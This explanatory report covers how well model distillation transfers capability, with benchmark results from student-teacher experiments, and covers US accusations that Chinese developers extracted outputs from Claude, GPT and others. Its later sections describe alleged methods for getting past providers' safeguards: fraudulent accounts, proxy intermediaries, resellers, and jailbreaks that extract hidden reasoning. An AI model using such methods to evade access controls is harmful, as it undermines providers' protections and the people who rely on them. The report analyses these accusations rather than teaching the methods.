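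The students copied ChatGPT's style almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13 percent of the time, and the student trained on the most data did so 81 percent of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83 percent of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 percent for LLaMA to 98 percent for the student. In one example, the researchers asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. The student's explanation was completely wrong, but it had an introduction, a list of differences and a closing summary, just as ChatGPT's did.

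Some of the style that student models copied from ChatGPT was useful. Students trained on more ChatGPT answers wrote less toxic text when given prompts designed to provoke it, because they had learned to decline as ChatGPT does. They learned this without any safety training of their own.

### Was the base model the bottleneck?

ChatGPT had learned far more from the web than LLaMA had, and Gudibande and colleagues thought it unreasonable to expect a dataset a thousand times smaller than the pre-training data to make up the difference. In their view, fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to bring out what it already knows. Imitating a better model can then do harm, because training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to guess. They advised open developers to build better base models instead. The researchers also argued that a company with a much stronger base model had relatively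 little to fear from imitation, while one that fine-tuned a freely available base model on private data was easier to copy.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) made the idea more precise. It measures a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance on it, when the program may use the model. After pre-training alone, strong performance is often possible but can require a program of megabytes or even gigabytes. Further training makes the model's existing abilities easier to use, so that a program of less than a kilobyte is enough.

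In other experiments from 2023, the base model also mattered most, but imitation brought noticeable gains. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, fine-tuned LLaMA on 12 different datasets. Training on ShareGPT conversations raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 14.5 to 27.0 percent on a test of grade-school mathematics and from 42.3 to 49.3 percent on MMLU. ChatGPT scored 76.0 and 67.9 percent, so the fine-tuned model closed about a fifth of the gap in mathematics and a quarter of the gap on MMLU. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA solved 50.0 percent of the mathematics problems without any fine-tuning.

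Zheng and colleagues also saw MMLU scores rise with more conversations. They gave the model five worked examples before each question, as Gudibande and colleagues did, so the testing method does not explain the disagreement. The flat results in *The False Promise* may be partly due to that team's training method or mix of data.

The content of the training examples made a large difference. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, training on Alpaca's short answers lowered the mathematics score from 14.5 to 9.5, whereas training on 100,000 examples with human-written reasoning steps raised it to 40.0. The researchers thought the score rose because the second dataset had many problems like those in the test, so the reasoning steps may not explain the whole gain.

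In June 2023, Microsoft introduced Orca, a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters trained on step-by-step explanations. Its researchers accepted that earlier imitations had learned style, but blamed the training data, which consisted mostly of bare answers to simple prompts. They collected about 5 million answers from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4, instructing both models to explain their reasoning. Orca roughly doubled Vicuna's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, and matched ChatGPT, but remained well behind GPT-4. Orca also had more than a hundred times as many training examples as Alpaca and a stronger teacher than Vicuna had, so these scores don't show how much of the gain came from the explanations.

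*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) separated style from reasoning more directly. It reports that models fine-tuned for mathematics and other multi-step problems learned the right style and format from about 100 examples, while their reasoning kept improving as the number of examples grew. From 2025 on, student models trained on long reasoning traces made large gains in mathematics and programming. These gains overturned the claim that imitation does little for problem-solving, but not the claim that a student depends heavily on its base model.

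## How much capability do students gain in controlled experiments?

Researchers can measure what distillation adds when they choose the teacher, the student and the data. In experiments since 2025, students have gained most of their teacher's ability in competition mathematics, somewhat less in science and programming, and much less in long programming tasks done as an agent.

### DeepSeek-R1's students

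DeepSeek gave its six students some of the same tests as their teacher. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition, and its 2024 edition had 30 problems. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions at doctoral level, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems. These are the percentages that *DeepSeek-R1* reports for a single attempt:

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
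|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

R1 has 671 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as the 32-billion-parameter student that came within 8 points of it on AIME. DeepSeek had the teacher's full reasoning traces, so the table shows how well distillation can work under good conditions.

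How much the students gained depends on where they started. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen's own instruction-following model of the same size and generation scored 26.7 on AIME and 49.0 on GPQA. Measured from those scores, the 32B student closed about 86 percent of the gap to R1 in mathematics and 58 percent in science.

The smallest student, with 1.5B parameters, is a more extreme case. It solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but did much worse in science and programming. Its GPQA score also overstates its ability, because guessing among four options gives about 25 percent. The student's margin over guessing was less than a fifth of R1's. On AIME, where guessing is almost useless, its score was more than a third of R1's.

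DeepSeek also tested whether a 32B model could do as well without a teacher. It ran reinforcement learning on Qwen's 32B base model for more than 10,000 steps, using mathematics, programming and science problems. The resulting model scored 47.0 on AIME, 55.0 on GPQA and 40.2 on LiveCodeBench, well below the distilled student on all three. In early experiments with a 7B and a 16B model, reinforcement learning had not meaningfully improved AIME scores, and the models' answers had grown longer but repetitive.

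Reinforcement learning worked much better on R1's far larger base model, and the students could then imitate R1. For a developer with a modest base model, imitating a strong reasoner was cheaper and more effective than trying to discover the same methods independently. DeepSeek did not run reinforcement learning on the students afterwards, though it expected this to improve them substantially.

### A thousand examples

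Muennighoff and colleagues wanted to know how little training data would be enough. They collected 59,029 questions and used Google's API to get a reasoning trace and an answer for each from Gemini Flash Thinking, a closed model. They then removed badly formatted examples and any question that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the rest, they picked 1,000 questions across 50 subject areas, favouring those with long reasoning traces.

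Fine-tuning Qwen's 32B instruction-following model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised its score from 26.7 to 50.0 on AIME and from 49.0 to 56.6 on GPQA. The researchers then added a method they called budget forcing. Whenever the student was about to end its reasoning, they suppressed the end marker and inserted the word "Wait", so that it continued and often corrected its mistakes. This raised the AIME score to 56.7, close to the 60.0 they measured for the teacher.

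The automatic grader judged the answer correct in only 53.6 percent of the 1,000 traces. The researchers kept the rest because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning.

Training on the selected thousand questions gave a score of 50.0 on AIME, compared with 36.7 for a thousand chosen at random from the pool and 53.3 for the full pool. This shows that a small, well-chosen set can work well. The researchers also concluded that more data adds little, but their results can't rule out a large benefit. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and their 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of using the full pool instead of the selected thousand ran from 13 points worse to 20 points better.

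### Does the data teach a skill or bring one out?

Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that the base model had already acquired the ability to reason from the trillions of tokens in its pre-training, and that fine-tuning "just activates it". Researchers call this elicitation. If this explanation is right, a distiller needs few answers from the teacher, but the base model firmly limits how capable the student can become. If the examples instead teach something new, the distiller needs many more of them but can make the student more capable.

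The small number of examples and the many wrong answers both point to elicitation. So does an experiment by Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) in *OpenThoughts*, a project that builds open datasets for training reasoning models. From 12,000 traces, they removed the passages where the teacher checks or reconsiders its work, which they located by phrases such as "but wait". This shortened the average trace from 11,600 tokens to 300. Students trained on the shortened traces averaged 26.3 on four tests instead of 51.4, and their AIME score fell from 34.0 to 5.0. Much of what a student gains seems to be the habit of working at length and checking itself. But the cut also removed most of the intermediate steps, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the habit from the effect of the content.

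More data keeps helping, which is the main evidence against pure elicitation, the view that training only brings out abilities the student already has. If that were true, the gains should stop early. But when Guha and colleagues trained students on increasingly large portions of a dataset of 1.2 million examples, scores on many tests were still rising at around a million. Scores did level off on two mathematics tests, but the students were already solving about nine in ten problems.

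The team also trained an 8B Llama model on 100,000 of these examples, which raised its AIME 2025 score from 0.3 to 30.3. Training on the same data raised a 7B Qwen model's score from 8.0 to 41.0. The Llama model improved a great deal even though it could solve almost none of the problems at first, but the Qwen model, which started with a higher score, still finished ahead.

A high score after fine-tuning doesn't show whether the student gained a new ability, because nobody knows what the original model could have done with the right prompt. One way to find out is to sample many answers from the original model and check whether any are correct. Muennighoff and colleagues ran a similar test on the original Qwen model, taking the most common of up to 64 answers, and it never matched the fine-tuned student. But a majority vote misses a correct answer that appears only once or twice in 64 attempts.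 The original model may have been able to solve these problems occasionally, and training on a thousand examples may have made it do so more reliably.

The two explanations can also both be true. A little data may bring a large first improvement by changing how the model uses the capabilities it already has, while each further improvement takes far more data.

### What determines a student's quality?

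The most systematic study of the teacher's role is by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained many pairs of teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned from the teacher's full probabilities during pre-training, so the setting differs from fine-tuning on purchased text. The researchers judged each model by its average loss on ordinary text, where lower is better, and fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss *L<sub>S</sub>*:

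*L<sub>S</sub>* = *L<sub>T</sub>* + *g* · (*A*/*N*<sup>*α*</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>*β*</sup>)<sup>*γ*</sup>,

with *g* = *L<sub>T</sub>*<sup>−*c*₀</sup> · [1 + (*L<sub>T</sub>*/(*d*₁*L*<sub>0</sub>))<sup>1/*f*₁</sup>]<sup>−*c*₁*f*₁</sup>.

Here *L<sub>T</sub>* is the teacher's loss, *N* the number of parameters in the student, *D* the number of tokens it trains on, and *L*<sub>0</sub> the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of data. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the experiments.

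The second term measures how far the student falls short of its teacher, and it shrinks as the student gets larger or is trained on more data. The teacher's size and training data do not appear separately, because they affected the student only through the teacher's loss.

Improving the teacher lowers its loss, *L<sub>T</sub>*, but raises the student's shortfall, *g*, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. If the teacher's loss falls by 0.10 but the student's shortfall grows by 0.15, the student ends up 0.05 worse. Beyond some point, a stronger teacher therefore produces a weaker student, an effect called the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues attribute it to the difference in the two models' ability to learn, which depends only partly on size.

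Distillation beat ordinary training only when the teacher already existed or had other uses, and when the student's data or computing budget stayed below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough data, ordinary training caught up. A distiller who uses another company's model meets the first condition without paying to train the teacher.

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained the same 1.7-billion-parameter student design under 24 teachers. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, one the same size as the student raised its accuracy on 15 benchmarks by an average of 4.3 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher and 2.8 percent for an 8-billion-parameter one. On text like the training data, the teacher's loss predicted the student's gain well, as Busbridge's team had found. Two teachers of different sizes but almost equal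 loss both improved the student's perplexity on such text by 4.3 percent. Benchmark accuracy followed the teacher's loss less closely, and the differences between teachers were small.

### The best model is not always the best teacher

Guha and colleagues studied the case closest to unauthorised distillation, in which the student trains only on text. They ran more than 1,000 experiments, mostly with 31,600 examples and the same 7B Qwen student, and changed one step of the process at a time.

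R1 outperformed QwQ-32B, another open-weight reasoning model, by 8 to 23 percent on three of the tests, but QwQ-32B was the better teacher. Students trained on QwQ-32B's mathematics traces averaged 44.2 across eight tests, compared with 41.6 for students trained on R1's traces and 30.6 for those trained on traces from a third teacher, Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

The team also compared R1 with a closed model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They had Claude answer the 1,000 questions from *s1*, reasoning included, and trained a student on the result. That student scored 51.5 on GPQA, while one trained on R1's answers to the same questions scored 63.6. Yet Claude itself scored about 76 on GPQA when given enough room to reason, above R1's 71.5. The two teachers were almost equally good for programming examples. Nobody has explained the GPQA difference, and the experiment covered only 1,000 questions. Still, paying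 for answers from the stronger model evidently does not guarantee a stronger student. The 2025 paper *In Good GRACEs* proposes a score for choosing teachers that combines the variety of a teacher's answers with how well they suit the student, so that distillers need not train a student on each candidate.

The choice of questions mattered more than the choice between QwQ and R1 as the teacher. With R1 writing all the answers, a student trained on the best source of programming questions had an average score 17.2 points higher than one trained on the worst. Sampling 16 answers to each question was a good way to enlarge the dataset.

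Discarding wrong answers brought no clear benefit in these experiments, though DeepSeek and many others treat it as an essential step. On an earlier version of the dataset, it lowered a 7B student's average from 45.0 to 41.9 but raised a 32B student's from 62.1 to 64.5. Perhaps a small student benefits from training on attempts at hard problems, even failed ones, while a larger one is harmed more by the mistakes.

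### Agents, programming and knowledge

Agents have to plan, act, read the results and recover from errors over many steps. The advice-based experiment by Luo and colleagues described earlier shows how unevenly such abilities transfer. These are the scores of the student with 4 billion parameters, working without its adviser:

| Type of task | Before training | After training | Adviser | Share of gap closed |
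|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual design | 36.0 | 48.2 | 50.4 | 85% |
| Shopping | 77.3 | 92.2 | 100.0 | 66% |
| General | 39.8 | 66.4 | 91.4 | 52% |
| Automated research | 46.1 | 55.5 | 83.6 | 25% |
| Programming | 27.3 | 36.7 | 78.1 | 19% |

The student gained least on programming and research, relative to the gap. Reinforcement learning without a teacher reached 32.0 in programming and 68.8 in the general category, more than the full method. Four of the five earlier methods for learning from a teacher's text made the student worse at programming, and all five made it worse at research.

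Results were similar for a larger student with 9 billion parameters, whose programming score rose from 26.6 to 38.3, though a far larger student might retain much more capability. These results still contrast sharply with DeepSeek's on LiveCodeBench. Solving a self-contained programming problem mostly takes reasoning, which a trace shows in full, but an agent also has to deal with its own mistakes, which a teacher's text seldom covers.

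Knowledge is another weak point, though there is less controlled evidence for it. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it takes to be distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tests that require a lot of recall. OpenAI has not published how it trains them, so the cause may be their size. Guha and colleagues tested their 7B student on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by subject experts. The student scored 10.2 after 1.2 million examples, while the model it started from scored 12.7, and adding data made no difference. The test may be too hard to tell small models apart at this level. But the result fits what one would expect, since a solved algebra problem contains a method that applies to thousands of others, while a fact about an enzyme helps only with questions about that enzyme.

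### Why benchmarks can overstate the transfer

If a distiller chooses prompts that resemble a test, the student improves more on the test than at the broader skill, even if no test question appears in the training data. For example, the pool of questions for *s1* included AIME problems from 1983 to 2021. Practising on past exams is a legitimate way to prepare, but it makes the score a weaker measure of general mathematical ability.

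Researchers can also fit their method to the test without meaning to. The 56.7% that Muennighoff and colleagues report for AIME 2024 was the best result from five settings of budget forcing. According to Guha and colleagues, the same student scored only 26.7% on AIME 2025. The student trained on R1's answers to the same training questions also scored 56.7% on the 2024 exam, but it scored 60.0% on the 2025 exam, ten problems more than the first student.

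Guha and colleagues guarded against this by setting four tests aside until they had finished designing their dataset. Their final 7B student scored 69.0 on AIME 2024, which they had used during development, and 53.3 on AIME 2025, which they had not. R1's 7B student fell from 51.3 to 38.0. The 2025 exam may have been harder, but R1 itself fell only from 79.8 to about 75, so the gap between R1 and its student grew from 28.5 points to about 37.

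Copies of test questions are easier to filter out. The team planted 3,092 copied or altered test questions in a dataset, and a filter like DeepSeek's, with an added check for overall similarity, missed only 12.

Even the scoring software can change the result. One student in the project scored 55.0 on a set of 500 mathematics problems when one program read its answers, and 82.2 when another did. Similarly, DeepSeek reported a GPQA score of 49.1 for its 7B student, but Guha's team measured 33.2. The team's own student scored 20.5 points above that measurement, but less than 5 points above DeepSeek's reported score.

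Some transfer to subjects outside the training data is real. Guha and colleagues often saw science scores rise after training on mathematics alone. However, the gains from different datasets were not additive. Students trained on two different programming datasets scored 47.3 and 36.7 on GPQA, but mixing either dataset with good science data produced a score of 52.7.

### Can a student surpass its teacher?

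A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would give every answer, right or wrong, with the same probability as the teacher, so imitation alone gives no reason to expect the student to be better. Imitation can also pass on errors that the student would otherwise have avoided. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) tested this with models that classify the debris of particle collisions. In all 30 pairings of teacher and student, the distilled student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. Distillation still removed many more mistakes than it added, because the teachers were better overall.

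However, students never imitate their teachers perfectly, and they usually have other sources to learn from, so a student can outperform its teacher. Busbridge and colleagues saw some students reach a lower loss than their teachers. Their formula rules this out because its second term is always positive, but it is accurate only to about 1 percent. Lu and Liu used a teacher with the same size and amount of training as the student, differing only in its random seed. Learning from both this teacher and the original text raised the student's benchmark accuracy by 1.5 percent over ordinary training, which put the student slightly ahead of its teacher.

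Filtering can give the student a better target than the teacher's average answer. R1 solves 79.8 percent of AIME 2024 problems in a single attempt, and 90.0 percent at least once in 64 attempts. A distiller who can check answers could collect correct solutions even to problems that R1 usually gets wrong. It is uncertain how much a student would gain from this, since filtering helped little in the *OpenThoughts* experiments.

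A student can also outscore its teacher by using more compute on each question. When DeepSeek took the most common of 64 answers, its 32B student scored 83.3 on AIME, above R1's single-attempt score. R1 reached 86.7 when it also used majority voting.

A student can learn mathematics from one teacher and programming from another. It could then be better overall than either teacher, even without surpassing either one in its own field. Lambert reports that developers increasingly rely on a form of on-policy distillation with more than one teacher.

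Reinforcement learning is the clearest way for a student to surpass its teacher, because it rewards correct answers whether or not the teacher would have given them. Two groups used it to train R1's 7B student further. The student's average over the 12 tests used by Guha and colleagues rose from 42.9 to 52.9 for one group and 51.6 for the other. The better of the two resulting models scored 71.0 on AIME 2024, up from the original student's 51.3 but still below R1.

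Some small students have outperformed their larger teachers when trained with a combination of rewards and on-policy distillation. In *Dr. OPD* (2026), a student with 1.7 billion parameters overtook its 4B teacher in mathematics. The method uses the correctness of the student's own answers to decide which of the teacher's corrections the student should follow most closely. With plain on-policy distillation, the student remained well behind the teacher. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) reports an 8B student that averaged 76.1 percent on six tests, against 73.8 percent for its 30B teacher. Standard on-policy distillation again produced a student that scored below the teacher.

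These teachers were small open-weight models, and the tests were mainly competition mathematics. A closed teacher hides its probabilities, but a distiller can still run ordinary reinforcement learning after imitation. How much the student gains from that depends on the distiller's own base model, problems and computing power. DeepSeek similarly concluded from its experiments that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the current limits may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

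## What are Chinese developers accused of, and on what evidence?

American AI companies and the US government accuse at least six Chinese developers of training models on the outputs of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok without permission. The American companies can see the requests sent to their servers, but only the accused developers know what their models were trained on. There is strong evidence that people at Chinese developers collected answers from American models, but much less that those answers were used to train particular products, except where Chinese researchers have published that they were.

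### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1 shook American markets in January 2025 because it rivalled leading American models at what seemed a small fraction of the cost. Soon afterwards, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began to investigate whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without permission, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). Some later accounts describe this inquiry as if it had reached a finding. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, reports that both companies claimed DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on ChatGPT. Neither company has published the results of the inquiry.

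David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models (quoted in WYSU, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models*, 2026). He did not say what the evidence was.

In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. The committee relied heavily on OpenAI, which told it that DeepSeek employees had got around protections in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning, and had used the models to grade answers and filter training data. The report added political weight to the accusation but little independent evidence.

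In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek writes that it trained R1's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and did not deliberately add text generated by OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that some of the web pages contained many answers from those models, so the base model may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly. This account is partly compatible with OpenAI's, because a company can use a rival's model to grade or filter its data without training on any text that model wrote.

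Accusers have also cited *DeepSeek-R1* as evidence. In written testimony to the House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood called R1 the product of a distillation attack and pointed out that DeepSeek had described using external data to improve it. But external data need not come from a competitor's model.

OpenAI gave more detail in a memo to the committee on 12 February 2026. According to the Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Arámburo, OpenAI said it had seen users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees develop ways around its access restrictions, including intermediaries that hid where requests came from. OpenAI also wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to automatically collect outputs for distillation. The Taipei Times adds that OpenAI had found networks of unauthorised resellers and linked most of the distillation it saw to China and some to Russia.

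The claim about the code is the most specific. Many legitimate customers write programs that send requests to an API, but OpenAI alleges that these programs existed to gather training data. The press accounts do not explain how OpenAI knew this or give the number of requests. They also describe the outputs as material for R1's successor, so the memo provides little evidence about how DeepSeek built R1 itself. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, nevertheless responded that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek". DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately reply to Reuters.

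### Anthropic's count of exchanges

Anthropic published figures on 23 February 2026. It attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three companies:

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | What linked the traffic to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
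| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, programming, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming by agents, use of software tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for almost four fifths of the total. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than one percent.

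Anthropic describes DeepSeek's requests in the most detail. Some asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. This would supply the detail that a summary of the reasoning leaves out. Others asked for inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably wanted these to train its own models to steer conversations away from such topics.

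A third group of requests had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, as a reward model does in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek could not have graded a whole training run with 150,000 exchanges, since the run for R1-Zero used more than 5 million answers. The number is closer to what a developer needs to train its own reward model. DeepSeek trained one of R1's reward models on 66,000 pairs of answers.

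Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions, which it based on internet addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same people and behaviour on their own platforms. The purpose is clearest for MiniMax, because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company collecting the best available training data would have a particular reason to switch quickly, though an ordinary customer might also move to a better model.

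Anthropic described this evidence without publishing the account records or the requests, so outsiders cannot check it. The company also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and argued in the same statement that distillation strengthens the case for them.

The disclosure drew a good deal of mockery. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that commentators recalled Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries. This complaint about double standards does not weaken the evidence. It matters more that Anthropic had announced no lawsuit against the three companies, because a court could have examined the records and heard the companies' side.

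Anthropic next accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of making 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by SCSP, an American think tank on technology and national security. The alleged total, about 640,000 exchanges a day, exceeds that for the other three companies combined. The requests reportedly concentrated on reasoning by agents, software engineering and long tasks. "Affiliated" is a loose term, and Alibaba is a very large company, so the figure alone does not show that the team behind its Qwen models received the data.

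### The White House memo

The White House adopted the accusation on 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote to the heads of federal agencies that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He attributed the campaigns to foreign entities "principally based in China". ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes a passage alleging that they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) to expose proprietary information.

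Kratsios also argued that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He added that developers who build on such "fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models.

It is unclear how much the government knew independently. The memo's "tens of thousands" of accounts is consistent with the 24,000 Anthropic had announced two months earlier. The day after the memo, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the three companies Anthropic had named. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which reports the instruction and argues for sanctions, acknowledges that the debate had until then rested on disclosures by the companies whose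 models were targeted. It also acknowledges that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one Chinese developer.

Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, replied that China opposed "the unjustified suppression of Chinese companies by the U.S." and attached great importance to intellectual property, according to WYSU.

Kratsios became more specific in June, when he accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then a new model (CyberScoop, *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*).

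### Six companies and their alleged teachers

The joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September 2026 goes much further than the memo. The agencies allege that six companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, and they list the models:

| Company | Alleged period | American models whose outputs it allegedly used |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 models from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families |
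| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | 18 models from the same four families |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Several Claude and Gemini models |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Four Claude models and five GPT models |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

The agencies also name several of the student models. They write that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on data from GPT-4o, and Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. They also allege that MiniMax improved its M2 model the same way, and StepFun its Step 4. For most of the companies, the skills they list include programming and acting as an agent, which matches Anthropic's description. For DeepSeek, they also list legal work, creative writing and question answering.

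The companies allegedly got access through cloud providers, services that pass requests on to many models, and grey-market resellers. They also allegedly bought subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers.

Parts of the advisory are inconsistent, despite its detail. The agencies write that DeepSeek used the 12 models to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, before any of the Claude, Gemini and Grok models on the list had come out. The agencies may mean the updated versions of both models that DeepSeek released during 2025. Even then the dates are wrong, because the agencies say the campaign ended in mid-2025, before GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September.

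The list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, which nobody needs a fraudulent account to use because OpenAI gives away its weights. It counts one Google image model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and under its nickname, Nano Banana. These mistakes are a reason not to rely on individual entries in the lists, but they do not show that the central accusation is false. The passages on each company give the agencies' conclusions but not the evidence for them.

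#### The $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the model on which it built R1, at $5.6 million. The NSA, CISA and FBI also call this figure misleading because it omits "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". DeepSeek's technical report says the figure covers only the computing for V3's final training and excludes earlier research and experiments.

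Whether distilled data would change the figure much depends on what "true cost" means. The agencies do not estimate it. If it means what DeepSeek paid, the amount may be small, since 4 billion tokens of output cost at most about $200,000 even at the 2026 prices quoted earlier. If it means what American companies spent to develop the abilities that DeepSeek allegedly copied, the omitted amount is very large. But no developer, including American companies that learn from published research, counts that kind of cost in its accounts.

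#### "The core" of a strategy

The advisory's most ambitious claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development, not a supplement. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The inference is weak because a company can run a large, well-organised operation to collect data that makes up a minor part of its training. To support the claim, the agencies would need to know what else went into the models and how much worse the models would be without the distilled data.

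#### What Beijing knew

The agencies are more careful about the Chinese government's role, writing that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence agencies conventionally use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55 to 80 percent, though the agencies do not state whether the advisory follows that scale. Awareness is also a much weaker claim than direction. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out both limits and warns against overstating the claim. CyberScoop, however, describes the practice as tacitly encouraged by Beijing, which is stronger than the agencies' wording.

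### How China replied

The Chinese government rejected the advisory the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The ministry urged the United States not to make unfounded accusations or smears. Liu Chang, a spokesman at the Chinese embassy in Washington, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's development in AI.

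China's commerce ministry gave the fullest reply, in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, but also defended distillation as a neutral technique that AI companies everywhere use to learn from one another's models. It said Washington had politicized a normal commercial matter to protect its monopoly on computing power and data, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the accusations as a pretext to act against Chinese companies.

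The ministry also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that some American companies, which it did not name, had disclosed that they distilled Chinese models. WYSU gives the related example of Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the programming tool Cursor, which acknowledged basing its latest product on an open-weight model from Moonshot. But Moonshot publishes that model's weights for others to build on, whereas the accusations against Moonshot concern fraudulent accounts and outputs that the seller forbids competitors to train on.

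Chinese officials had taken a similar position in private. In July 2026, US Commerce Department officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that collecting model outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, attributes this account to people familiar with the talks.

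In these replies, the officials dispute the American description of distillation more than the facts. They do not address the accounts, the number of exchanges or the researchers whom Anthropic says it identified. None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. Nobody has publicly offered another explanation for the traffic, but the companies' silence is not an admission, since a company that expects sanctions or a lawsuit has good reasons to say nothing.

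### What Chinese researchers have published

Some of the clearest evidence that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models comes from their own publications. For the same investigation, Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, many of which describe the practice openly.

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported that they had selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, then its leading reasoning model, and translated them with GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen model. They also warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's next breakthrough.

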